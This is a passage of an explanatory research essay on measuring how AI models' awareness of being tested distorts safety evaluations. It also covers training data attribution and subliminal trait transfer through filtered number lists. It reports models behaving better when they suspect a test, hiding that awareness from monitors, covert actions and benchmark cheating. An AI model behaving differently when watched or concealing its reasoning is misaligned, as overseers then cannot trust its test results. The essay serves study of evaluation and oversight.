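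The test overstates the benefit here because training raises awareness and awareness lowers misbehaviour. If awareness made misbehaviour more likely, for instance because the model thought nobody could get hurt, the same rise in awareness would make the test understate the benefit.

### The trouble with comparing aware and unaware runs

In the calculation, we assumed that 12% and 8% are the rates we would see if someone switched off awareness in every run. But a developer's records show how the model behaved in the runs where it happened not to notice the test, and those runs may differ from the rest.

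Suppose the developer ran 1,000 different scenarios. The original model was unaware of the test in 800 and misbehaved in 96 of them. The trained model was unaware in 200 and misbehaved in 16. If those 200 were the most realistic scenarios, the original model may have misbehaved in 16 of them too. Its other 80 cases would then come from the 600 less realistic scenarios in which only the trained model noticed the test. The rate among unaware runs still falls from 12% to 8%, but training has not changed the rate in the 200 realistic scenarios. The developer cannot tell from the records what the trained model would do in the other 600 if it failed to notice the test. Comparing only unaware runs creates the same kind of bias as comparing only bathtubs with the same water level.

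Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, commented on being in a test about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's automated audit, which puts a model through many simulated situations. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of findings from Mythos Preview's system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model), notes that clear cases of this appeared mainly in extreme scenarios and in ones designed to look like tests. An extreme scenario can change behaviour by itself, whether or not the model recognises it as artificial.

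Behaviour can also affect the measure of awareness. Anthropic attributed the rise in comments mainly to more refusals and to changes in how the model worded them. If a model mentions testing as part of a refusal, awareness and good behaviour will appear together in the records even if awareness did not cause the refusal.

Researchers therefore try to change the model's awareness of being tested and see how its behaviour responds. They have done this by editing the model's reasoning, altering its internal activity and telling it about the test.

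### Editing the reasoning

In 2025, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied training against scheming. They taught OpenAI's o3 to reason, before acting, about written rules against covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information from a user. In a broad set of tests that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. The training also made the model more aware that it was being tested, and this awareness could have caused part of the fall.

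Schoen and colleagues tested whether awareness of being evaluated affected the model's behaviour by changing what its reasoning said about evaluation. Donnelly and colleagues summarise the finding as a change in covert actions when evaluation-aware reasoning is added or removed. Adding it made covert actions rarer, and removing it made them more common. Schoen and colleagues therefore could not rule out that awareness explained part of the fall in covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. That fall is a total effect. The edits show that an indirect effect through awareness exists, but not how much of the fall it explains.

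Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) reached a different result with open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. They also edited the models' reasoning to insert or remove remarks that a question looked like a test, and found that this had at most a small effect on the models' answers to benchmark questions.

The two findings are compatible because Schoen and colleagues measured covert actions in tasks where a model had something to hide, whereas Knecht and colleagues measured benchmark answers. Both also changed the written form of the belief. The belief may survive the removal of a sentence, just as a model can return to an idea that researchers delete from its reasoning. Inserting a sentence may change more than the belief. If the sentence mentions a test of honesty, for example, the model also learns which behaviour the testers want.

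### Damping internal signs of awareness

Developers can instead look for patterns of internal activity that distinguish tests from real use, weaken those patterns, and repeat the test. This could reduce the model's awareness of being tested even when its output never mentions it.

Marius Hobbhahn's talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes how Anthropic did this for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers first found features that had become much more prominent during alignment training, many of them related to fake or suspicious content, fiction or AI safety. When they suppressed some of these features, such as those for suspicious content, the model mentioned testing much less and misbehaved more, and its results moved towards those of its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. This experiment is close to the one needed in the invented example, because it suppresses something that training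 had strengthened.

In later system cards, the effect of damping awareness varied by behaviour. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, it made Mythos Preview cooperate more with misuse but had little effect on deception. The model's rates of misbehaviour stayed below those of older models, which suggests that awareness did not account for the whole improvement. In Claude Opus 4.7, however, the same kind of experiment increased deception more than it had in earlier models, so a reassuring result for one model is weak evidence about its successor.

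Another problem with the method is that a pattern distinguishing tests from real use may itself influence refusals. Weakening it could then change behaviour independently of the model's belief that it is being tested. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues tried to measure this in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026).

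Researchers looked for neurons whose activity differed between sentences that mentioned a test and other sentences in the same reasoning. They then fixed those neurons at their average activity in the other sentences. To rule out any effect from removing mentions of testing, they used only questions on which the model didn't mention testing with or without this change. Fixing 30,000 of these neurons reduced the refusal rate on those questions from 56.5% to 46.4%. Doing the same to randomly chosen neurons reduced it to 54.5%.

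Feng and colleagues then compared refusal rates on 440 questions, each run three times, under three conditions:

- **A:** the model runs normally.
- **B:** the researchers hold the neurons fixed.
- **C:** they hold the neurons fixed but preserve the part of the layer's output that pushes towards refusal.

B and C differ only in the push towards refusal, which accounted for 48–57% of the fall in refusals from A to B. The rest of the fall is the difference between A and C. Runs in which the model had originally mentioned testing contributed 4–10% of the total fall, with a margin of error that included zero. The other 39–47% came from runs with no such mention, and could be due to weaker unspoken awareness of being tested or to other internal changes.

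So around half of the apparent effect of awareness on refusal may be a side effect of the intervention. Feng and colleagues measured the push towards refusal after suppressing awareness, so their figure includes any interaction between the two. Removing the push first might give a different share, so the share is not a fixed property of the model.

The choice of mediator also matters. If the mediator is the model's belief, the push towards refusal is a separate route from the neurons to the outcome, but if it is the activity of the neurons themselves, the push is part of its effect. A developer who wants to know how the model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test needs to treat the belief as the mediator, unless failing to recognise a test would also deactivate the same neurons.

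A smaller intervention, which held only 1,000 neurons fixed, came closer to separating the two. In a test of harmful agent tasks, the model mentioned testing much less often but still refused at near its usual rate. This agrees with Knecht and colleagues' finding that the statements themselves have little influence.

Feng and colleagues found that training can raise a model's awareness of being tested, though they did not study how safety training works through that awareness. They compared three stages in the training of OLMo 3, an open model. The model mentioned testing about equally often after the first two stages, which used example answers and preferences between answers, and much more often after the third, which rewarded it for answers that a program could check.

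### Telling the model about the test

The simplest intervention is to tell the model it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%.

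The improvement from one model to the next is 23 points without the line and 46 points with it. Neither figure is the controlled direct effect with awareness absent, because a model may suspect a test even if nobody mentions one. The results come from a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls them very tentative. But there was another sign that tests with planted temptations might make the newer model look better behaved than it is. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated on most of these tests, but it did cheat on an ordinary coding benchmark task with a flaw it could exploit.

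Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, so the tests made them look less safe than they were in real use.

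Telling the models that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them what it was meant to measure changed success rates substantially, in one direction when the stated objective was right and in the other when it was wrong. The gaps between tests and real use were also largest in the models that most often stated a wrong objective in their reasoning. For instance, a model might mistake a test of caution for a test of persistence and proceed despite a warning that it would have heeded in real use.

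This result makes it harder to treat awareness as a mediator with two values, aware and unaware. Two models may both recognise a test but hold different beliefs about its purpose, and awareness may then improve one model's behaviour and worsen the other's. The average effect across the two models could be close to zero even though each effect is large. Holding awareness fixed at "aware" also does not define a single condition in which to measure a controlled direct effect, because beliefs about the test's purpose can still vary.

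### Awareness that the model never writes down

Most measures of evaluation awareness use a second language model to read the tested model's reasoning and flag any statement about being in a test. This counts only what the tested model writes. When the number of statements falls, the tested model may be recognising fewer tests, or it may be recognising them without mentioning it.

The second possibility can ruin an attempt to isolate the effect of training. Return to the invented example, and suppose that the original model always mentions its awareness but the trained model does so in only a quarter of aware runs. Mentions then appear in 20% of runs both before and after training, so awareness seems not to have changed. The runs without a mention now combine 60% of all runs, in which the model is silently aware and misbehaves 0.5% of the time, with the 20% in which it is truly unaware and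 misbehaves 8% of the time. Their combined rate is

(0.6 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 8%) / 0.8 ≈ 2.4%

The researcher reports that misbehaviour in "unaware" runs fell from 12% to 2.4%, a drop of 9.6 points. The true figure is 4 points, so trying to remove the influence of awareness has produced a worse estimate than the uncorrected 8 points.

AISI found that a newer Claude model recognised evaluations more often than its predecessor when asked, but mentioned them less often unprompted. Donnelly and colleagues report that AISI asked both models after an interaction whether they had been in an evaluation. Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time, and its successor, Opus 4.6, did so 45.5% of the time. Spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. The question may have prompted the recognition, so the higher figure doesn't prove that Opus 4.6 noticed more tests while it was working.

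Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 describes rates of evaluation awareness as significant and "not always verbalized". The *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026) adds that the newer model is among the best the company has tested at controlling what its written reasoning contains. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built simple detectors, called probes, that read the internal activity of six open models. For every model, the probe could tell benchmark prompts from real conversations better than chance, but a language model judge found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of the outputs. The probe's reading of a prompt also poorly predicted whether the model would mention testing, with a rank correlation that never exceeded 0.19. The probes'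 success does not establish that the models believed they were being tested, because the probes may have been responding to the way benchmark questions are written.

Donnelly and colleagues built a test case for such methods. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a particular symbol to its answer when it recognised an evaluation, without discussing evaluation in its reasoning. On one set of general knowledge questions, the symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers, although only 17% of the reasoning treated the prompt as a test question. The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from the model's earlier internal activity, using ten probes, 22 measures based on a method that translates activity into words, and language models trained to answer questions about another model's activity. None worked reliably, even though the model relied on fairly obvious cues.

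For Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, an investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the review linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of them, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the system card gives little indication of whether awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't adjust the test results for the effect of awareness.

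UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This figure and the 43% measure different things, since a model can consider a possibility without acting on it. But a rate of 96% leaves only about 40 runs in 1,000 that show how the model behaves when it does not consider this possibility, and those runs probably come from unusual scenarios. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that help people oversee models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

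### What explains the conflicting results

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between models. One added line changed Fable 5.1's behaviour by 4 points and Fable 5.2's by 27. Donnelly and colleagues also cite Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), who found that strengthening or weakening a model's awareness of being tested had effects that differed in size and direction between models. The small effects that Knecht and colleagues found in open models may therefore be weak evidence about the latest commercial ones.

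The effect of a model's belief that it is being tested also depends on the behaviour. Believing that it is being watched may affect whether a model cheats, but not how it answers a factual question. In Mythos Preview, damping this awareness affected two kinds of misbehaviour differently.

The hardest differences to resolve come from the interventions, because none of them changes only the model's belief that it is being tested. Removing a sentence can leave the belief in place, which makes the effect of awareness look too small. Damping internal activity can weaken refusals directly, which makes the effect look too large. Adding a line to the prompt can reveal what the testers want. There is good evidence that awareness changes some models' behaviour in some tests, but not enough to support a general correction for developers to apply to their scores.

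A better experiment would take the same model before and after safety training, lower both versions' awareness of being tested, and compare their misbehaviour. It would also need a control for side effects, such as the restored push towards refusal in Feng and colleagues' study, and a measure of awareness that doesn't depend on the model mentioning it.

Developers can also try to keep the model from suspecting a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, take real conversations with a recently deployed model, with identifying details removed, and have a new model continue each one from its beginning. These conversations come from ordinary use, so they should contain fewer cues that reveal a test. The method estimates behaviour in conditions close to deployment, and developers don't have to locate and suppress a belief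 inside the model. But the conversations record what people asked of an earlier model, so they may miss situations that arise only when users give the new one harder or longer tasks.

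## Tracing behaviour to training examples in a fixed dataset

The experiments described so far change a trained model's input or internal activity. A developer may also want to know which training examples are responsible for a behaviour, such as flattering users or giving dangerous answers. Researchers call this problem training data attribution.

The treatment is the weight of one training example, which is 1 if training uses the example as usual and 0 if it leaves the example out. The outcome is the final model's behaviour, such as its loss (a measure of error) on a chosen test question, called the query. The mediators are the training updates that come after the example. They depend on the example even when the rest of the dataset stays the same, because each update starts from the parameters that earlier updates produced.

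### Four meanings of influence

Most models learn by gradient descent. At each step, the algorithm takes a batch of examples and computes the gradient of their loss, which is the direction in which changing the parameters raises the loss fastest. It then moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η gₜ

Here θₜ is the list of parameters at step t, gₜ is the average gradient of the batch, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

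Researchers use "influence" for at least four different effects of a training example on the query:

| Quantity | What the researcher changes | What can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate effect | The example's contribution to one update | Nothing, because the researcher measures the query's loss straight after the update |
| Total derivative | The example's weight, by a tiny amount | All later updates |
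| Removal of one occurrence | One batch in one training run, which loses the example | All later updates, with the same batches in the same order |
| Leave-one-out retraining | The dataset, which lacks the example from the start | The whole of training |

TracIn, a method from 2020, estimates immediate effects. At several saved copies of the model from different points in training, called checkpoints, it calculates

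η × (gradient of the query's loss) · (gradient of the example's loss)

and adds up the results. The product is positive if a step that reduces the example's loss also reduces the query's. In-run Shapley, from *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2025), also starts from the change in loss at each step, and divides the credit for it among the examples in the batch.

Unrolled differentiation calculates the total derivative by following a small change in the example's weight through every later training step. All four quantities are defined on the assumption that the other training data stays fixed, which is false if the model generates some of that data itself.

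### How later steps shrink an early update

Suppose that leaving an example out of one step shifts the parameters by d. The next gradient then differs by about Hd, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. After the next step the shift is

d − ηHd = (I − ηH) d

where I is the identity matrix. Every further step multiplies the shift by another such factor. If the example was in the batch at step t and training ends after step T − 1, then

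final shift = (I − ηH_{T−1}) … (I − ηH_{t+2}) (I − ηH_{t+1}) d

The effect on the query is roughly this final shift multiplied by the gradient of the query's loss. This is a total effect, because the later updates can change when the example is removed. If we hold those updates at their original values, every factor becomes I and the shift reaches the end of training at full size. The resulting effect on the query is the direct effect of removing the example, with the later updates as mediators.

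In a direction where the curvature is always σ, K further steps multiply the shift by (1 − ησ)ᴷ. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 20 further steps, the fraction that remains is

curvature 1: (1 − 0.1)²⁰ ≈ 0.12

curvature 0.01: (1 − 0.001)²⁰ ≈ 0.98

Take two examples that reduce the query's loss by the same amount when training uses them, one by moving the parameters in the steep direction and the other in the flat one. Their immediate effects are equal, but 20 steps later the first retains 12% of its effect and the second 98%, a difference of about eightfold. In the steep direction the rest of the data strongly constrains the parameters, so later steps pull them back, much as later components of a language model make up for a missing attention head. Few examples constrain the flat direction, so the early update survives. (Where the curvature is negative, later steps enlarge the shift.)

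The sign of an example's effect can also change. Suppose that one example reduces the query's loss by 1 through the steep direction and raises it by 0.5 through the flat one. Its immediate net effect is to reduce the loss by 0.5. After 20 steps, the reduction has shrunk to 0.12 and the increase to 0.49, so the example has raised the loss by 0.37. These numbers are invented, and the experiments below test how well methods rank examples or datasets, not how often signs reverse.

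Following every training step exactly takes a lot of computation. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) knew of no case where this had been done for a model with more than 300,000 parameters. Their method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as steady within each. The product then becomes approximately e^(−ηKσ), which gives 0.14 and 0.98 in the worked example. SOURCE needs only a handful of checkpoints, and they applied it to models with up to 120 million parameters.

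### What influence functions estimate

Influence functions are an older method from statistics. The influence score of an example is

(gradient of the query's loss) · H⁻¹ (gradient of the example's loss)

with both gradients and the Hessian taken from the final model. Multiplying by H⁻¹ divides each part of the example's gradient by the curvature in that direction, so flat directions count for more. In theory, the score shows how the query's loss would change if the example had slightly less weight and training again found the lowest point of the total loss. This assumes that there is a single lowest point and that training reaches it. A simple model such as regularised logistic regression can meet these conditions, but neural networks generally don't.

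*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) compared influence scores with the effects of removing single training examples, using five image classifiers trained on handwritten digits. When the researchers retrained from scratch without the example, the rank correlation between the scores and the effects was between −0.08 and 0.12, so the scores gave almost no information about the order of the true effects. When they instead continued training from the final parameters without the example, the correlation ranged from −0.51 to 0.58.

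They traced the mismatch to five sources. Three of them are differences in the question:

- Retraining starts afresh, whereas an influence function starts from the trained model.
- Researchers add a "damping" term so that they can invert the Hessian, and this term in effect keeps the parameters close to where they were.
- The calculation treats the final parameters as the lowest point even if training stopped early. Real retraining may change the model simply by training it for longer.

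The other two are errors in answering the question. One comes from the linear approximation and the other from inverting the Hessian imprecisely. For most of the networks, these errors were at least ten times smaller.

What influence functions approximate in practice is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). To calculate it directly, start from the trained model and find the parameters that minimise

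change in predictions on the training data − ε × (loss on the example) + (λ/2) × (distance from the trained parameters)²

where ε is the weight to take away from the example and λ is the damping. The influence scores had rank correlations of 0.52 to 0.99 with this quantity. They therefore describe how the trained model would change if it had to fit one example less well while otherwise changing as little as possible. That is useful for finding mislabelled examples, but a developer who wants to know whether the behaviour would have appeared without the example is asking about retraining.

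*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied this interpretation to large language models. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents the PBRF as the solution to the original formulation's poor performance.

Influence functions are also connected to the total derivative. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) proved in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that unrolled differentiation approaches the influence function if training runs long enough, the learning rate falls suitably and the parameters settle at a local minimum. The proof doesn't require the loss to have a single lowest point and, apart from some technical conditions, excludes only directions in which the loss is completely flat. In a small regression task, the correlation between the two methods' predictions reached about 90% late in training. Influence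 functions can therefore approximate how one long run would have responded to a change in the training data, even when they cannot predict the result of a new run from a different starting point.

### How well the methods predict retraining

Because removing a single example usually changes little, researchers often test attribution methods on large groups of examples. They draw random halves of the dataset, typically 100, train models on them, and record how well each model handles a query. They also add up the attribution scores of the examples in each half. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these sums and the models' measured performance. A score of 1 means the method ranked the halves perfectly.

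Bae, Lin and colleagues calculated this score for a small network that classifies pictures of clothing. The last column uses each method's attributions averaged over ten separately trained models.

| Method | What it estimates | Score from one model | Score from ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| HYDRA (fast version) | Effect with later updates held fixed | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TracIn | Sum of immediate effects | 0.20 | 0.21 |
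| Influence functions | PBRF | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE | Total derivative, averaged over runs | 0.46 | 0.53 |

The two methods that ignore the response of later steps did worst. HYDRA's low score fits the shrinkage formula, since HYDRA treats the curvature as zero and so assumes that later steps don't shrink early updates. But TracIn did better than influence functions when the researchers mislabelled 30% of the data and stopped training after three passes, though SOURCE still did better than both.

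Influence functions are weak partly because the H⁻¹ term is approximated crudely. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) computed it more accurately. Influence functions then scored around 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 with several models. For a convolutional image network, the score from several models rose from 0.25 to 0.6. Scores got worse when they discarded the flat directions, as some faster methods do. We would expect this if early updates survive mainly in those directions. Testing against retraining also takes a lot of compute, and for GPT-2 they had to fine-tune 1,000 models.

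All the methods that Bae, Lin and colleagues tested did much worse at predicting the effect of removing one example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". Two training runs on the same data differ because of random starting points and batch order, and this difference can be far larger than the effect of one example. On this view, a method should predict how removing an example changes the range of models that training might produce.

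An average can leave out part of that change. In an artificial regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one data point changed the average prediction most, while removing another changed it only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. Someone who ranks examples by their average effect would miss the second point's role in keeping predictions consistent between runs.

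We can avoid this noise by asking about one particular run. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) removed one occurrence of an example and repeated the remaining steps with the same batches. They compared the results with two versions of unrolled differentiation. One uses the product formula above, which assumes plain gradient descent. The other follows AdamW, the method developers use to train most modern models. AdamW rescales each parameter's updates using running averages of past gradients.

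| Model | Learning rate | Rank correlation, plain formula | Rank correlation, AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Using the wrong training rule roughly halved the correlation in these cases. The remaining errors grew with the learning rate and the number of training steps left, because each step adds to the error of the linear approximation. In tests on small image classifiers, the AdamW formula ranked the examples in a batch almost perfectly near the end of training. An accurate score for a recently used example is therefore weak evidence that the same method works for an early one. The largest model tested was Llama 3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters.

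Deng and colleagues then used the scores to choose training data, looking K steps ahead. K = 0 gives the immediate effect, and a K that covers the rest of training gives the total effect. For a small digit classifier, the best K rose from 5 to 10 to 25 as the learning rate fell. Looking a short way ahead matched or beat scores from the whole run in all four of their settings. A longer horizon includes more of an example's consequences but also more approximation error, so this result doesn't mean that the total effect is the wrong target.

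### Subliminal learning

Developers often look for the source of a behaviour in a simpler way, by searching the training data for content that resembles it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues showed how badly this can fail. The experiment has four steps:

1. Give a "teacher" model a trait, for instance with an instruction that it loves cats.
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
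3. Fine-tune a "student", usually a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the lists that remain.
4. Ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) explains that the control is a second student, trained on number lists from a model without the trait. Cloud and colleagues found that students acquired their teachers' preferences. They also tried computer code and written reasoning, but *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) notes that number lists gave the strongest effect.

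Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 lists per dataset. Before training, the student model, Qwen2.5-7B, mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training on lists from a teacher model that favoured wolves, the figure was as high as 50.4%. When they told the student during training and testing that it was ChatGPT, the figure reached 97.9%. The total effect of the data was therefore large, although a search of the lists would find nothing about wolves.

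The effect is also fragile. The students learned through LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model's weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect depended heavily on the size of that addition, called its rank. Under the default Qwen system prompt, which was also used in training, students mentioned wolves in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. Without a system prompt, the rank-32 student mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of answers, so a test under a single prompt could miss a trait that appears under another.

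The measured effect also depends on which outcome is chosen. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) compared teachers that loved owls or the colour crimson with teachers that hated them. Students of the loving teachers named owls as their favourite in 9% of answers and crimson in 65%, compared with 0% and 3% for students of the hating teachers. But the students' internal representations of unrelated pictures moved towards owls or crimson by a similar amount whether the teacher loved or hated them. Someone who measured only stated preferences would conclude that the hating teachers had passed on little or nothing.

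### Do teacher and student need a shared starting model?

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the common origin of teacher and student. A simplified version of the argument runs as follows. Let the teacher's parameters be the student's plus a small change δ. On any set of prompts, their outputs differ by about Jδ, where J describes how the outputs respond to the parameters. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by ηJᵀJδ, and the overlap of this movement with δ is

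δᵀ(ηJᵀJδ) = η|Jδ|²

which is never negative. The student moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, even if the prompts have nothing to do with the trait. If the two models start from different parameters, the same J no longer describes both, and the argument fails. It also applies most directly to teachers with altered parameters, whereas many experiments merely give the teacher an instruction.

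Cloud and colleagues found that traits did not pass between models that started from independent random parameters, which suggested that teacher and student must start from the same initial parameters. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) defends this view, arguing that the student must share the internal structures that turn a preference into a pattern of numbers. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the initial parameters, the order and source of the training text, and the model's size and architecture, and found that teacher and student did not have to share any of them. A shared starting model may still make transfer easier, but a developer cannot rule out subliminal learning because the teacher belongs to a different model family.

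### What content filtering can establish

A filter can show that a dataset contains no mention of a trait in any form the filter recognises. If a student still acquires the trait from the filtered data, the experiment shows that such mentions are not needed. In terms of mediation, the treatment is the teacher's trait, the mediator is the recognisable content of the data, and the outcome is the student's preference. The filter blocks the route through recognisable content but leaves open any route through other patterns in the data, so data that passes the filter could still affect the student's trait.

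Those patterns are real properties of the data, and other methods can detect some of them. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) tested whether number lists from an owl-loving teacher could be distinguished from those of a train-loving one. One method used the probabilities that a plain text-predicting model gives to the numbers. Given 30 lists at a time, it ranked an owl set above a train set 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two language models prompted to classify the lists scored 61% and 68%. The first method's score fell to 70% when the comparison lists came from a teacher with no special instruction, which is closer to a developer's problem.

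Researchers can locate the patterns more directly by intervening on the data. According to Nief and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues identified the tokens at which teacher and student would make different predictions, and the effect vanished when they excluded these tokens from the student's training. Shuffling the numbers also eliminates the effect.

Rewording can offer similar protection when someone else rewords the teacher's output. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), however, the teacher itself paraphrased sentences unrelated to animals, and the researchers kept only faithful paraphrases. Students trained on them still named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than the comparison students when the teacher preferred dolphins, and eagles 11.1 points more often when it preferred eagles. The effect for owls was not statistically significant.

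To measure a dataset's total effect on a trait, a developer has to train a student model on the dataset and compare that model with a control. This reveals an effect only if the developer thinks to test for the trait and uses prompts that bring it out. A record of which model produced the data, and with what instructions, can help the developer choose traits to test even when the content gives no clue.

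## Tracing behaviour to experience the model generated itself

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the rewards its actions receive. Each experience changes the model, which affects how it acts and what data it gathers next, so methods for a fixed dataset don't carry over directly. To work out how the final model would have differed without one experience, we first have to decide what happens to the data that came after it.

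Replay trains the altered model on the later data as recorded, whereas recollection lets the altered model gather its own. In both cases the treatment is again the weight of the experience in training, the mediator is the later data, and the outcome is the final model's behaviour. Recollection gives the total effect of the experience, while replay gives a direct effect because it holds the later data fixed. Under replay, later updates can still change in response to the model's changed parameters, and the direct effect includes those changes.

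Replay and recollection are the same when the dataset is fixed. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) shows how much they can differ when the model generates its own data.

### A two-step bandit

A bandit is a repeated choice between options, called arms, with unknown payoffs. Suppose a learner chooses between arm 1 and arm 0 twice, and each pull pays either 1 or nothing. The learner's policy is p, its probability of choosing arm 1. In Rege's version, each pull changes the log-odds of arm 1, ln(p/(1 − p)), by

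η × weight × reward × (1/p) after a pull of arm 1

−η × weight × reward × (1/(1 − p)) after a pull of arm 0

where η is the learning rate. A reward makes the learner more likely to choose the same arm again, and the change is larger if the learner was unlikely to choose it. A pull that pays nothing leaves the policy as it was.

Suppose the learner first pulls arm 1 and gets a reward of 1. To measure the effect of this experience, we set its weight to 0, so the pull still happens but the learner doesn't learn from it. Under replay, the second round keeps the arm and reward from the original run. Under recollection, the learner chooses again in the second round, and is now less likely to choose arm 1.

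Rege measures the effect of a single occurrence, because the same pull and reward can have a different effect at another point in training. The calculation therefore holds fixed everything up to and including that occurrence. Recollection then averages over what could have happened next.

### An experience with opposite effects

Rege proves that the replay and recollection effects of an experience can have opposite signs. The proof, in the appendix, uses a rewarded pull. The main text illustrates the result with a different case, a learner that gets no reward from the worse arm and therefore shifts towards the better one. But under the paper's update rule, a reward of zero changes nothing, so this experience would have no effect under replay or recollection.

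In the proof, p starts at 1/4 and the first learning rate is (ln 3)/4. Arm 1 always pays, and arm 0 pays almost as often. The proof covers a range of values for the rest, from which we can take a 95% chance that arm 0 pays and a second learning rate of 2. The first pull is of arm 1 and pays 1, which raises p to 1/2. If the learner doesn't learn from this pull, p stays at 1/4. The second round then has three possible results:

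| Second round | Chance if first pull used | Chance if left out | Final p if first pull used | Final p if left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 pays | 50% | 25% | 0.982 | 0.999 |
| Arm 0 pays | 47.5% | 71.25% | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| Arm 0 doesn't pay | 2.5% | 3.75% | 0.500 | 0.250 |

When the learner uses the first pull, the average final p is 0.512. To replay training without it, we combine the final values in the last column with the original chances, which gives 0.516. To recollect, we combine them with the chances in the third column, which gives 0.275. Therefore

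replay effect = 0.512 − 0.516 = −0.004

recollection effect = 0.512 − 0.275 = +0.237

According to replay, being rewarded for choosing arm 1 made the learner slightly less likely to choose it in the end. This is because a learner with p at 1/4 reacts more strongly to a reward from arm 1, and less strongly to one from arm 0, than a learner with p at 1/2. Recollection also accounts for the fact that, without that reward, the learner would have been half as likely to choose arm 1 in the second round, where a single reward nearly determines the policy.

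The replay effect is the total direct effect of the first pull on the final policy, and the remaining 0.241 is the pure indirect effect through the second round's data. Holding the second round at what the learner would have gathered without the first pull instead gives the pure direct effect, which is +0.002. The sign of the direct effect therefore depends on which data we hold fixed. Because the replay effect is so close to zero, a researcher who relied on it would mainly err by dismissing an important experience as irrelevant.

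### The term that replay leaves out

For small changes in the weight of an experience, Rege proves that

recollection effect = average replay effect + Σ (change in the probability of c) × (outcome after c)

where the sum runs over every possible sequence c of later data. The effects here are rates of change as the weight moves away from 1. In the bandit, the average replay effect is −0.012 and the sum is 0.258, so the recollection effect is 0.246. The sum is zero if the later data don't depend on the learner, or if every sequence leads to the same outcome.

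Rege proves that running more replays is not enough, in general, to recover the missing term. The proof uses two environments that look identical even to a researcher who knows how likely every possible sequence was in the original training and what outcome each sequence would produce at any weight of the experience.

The learner's state in this example is one number. It is 0 if the learner uses the first experience as usual and −1 if it leaves the experience out. The next observation is 1 with probability

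1 / (1 + e^(−γ × state))

and 0 otherwise, where γ is a property of the environment. The outcome is simply this observation. In the original training the state is 0, so the probability is 1/2 whatever the value of γ. Replay fixes the observation, and with it the outcome, so it finds no effect.

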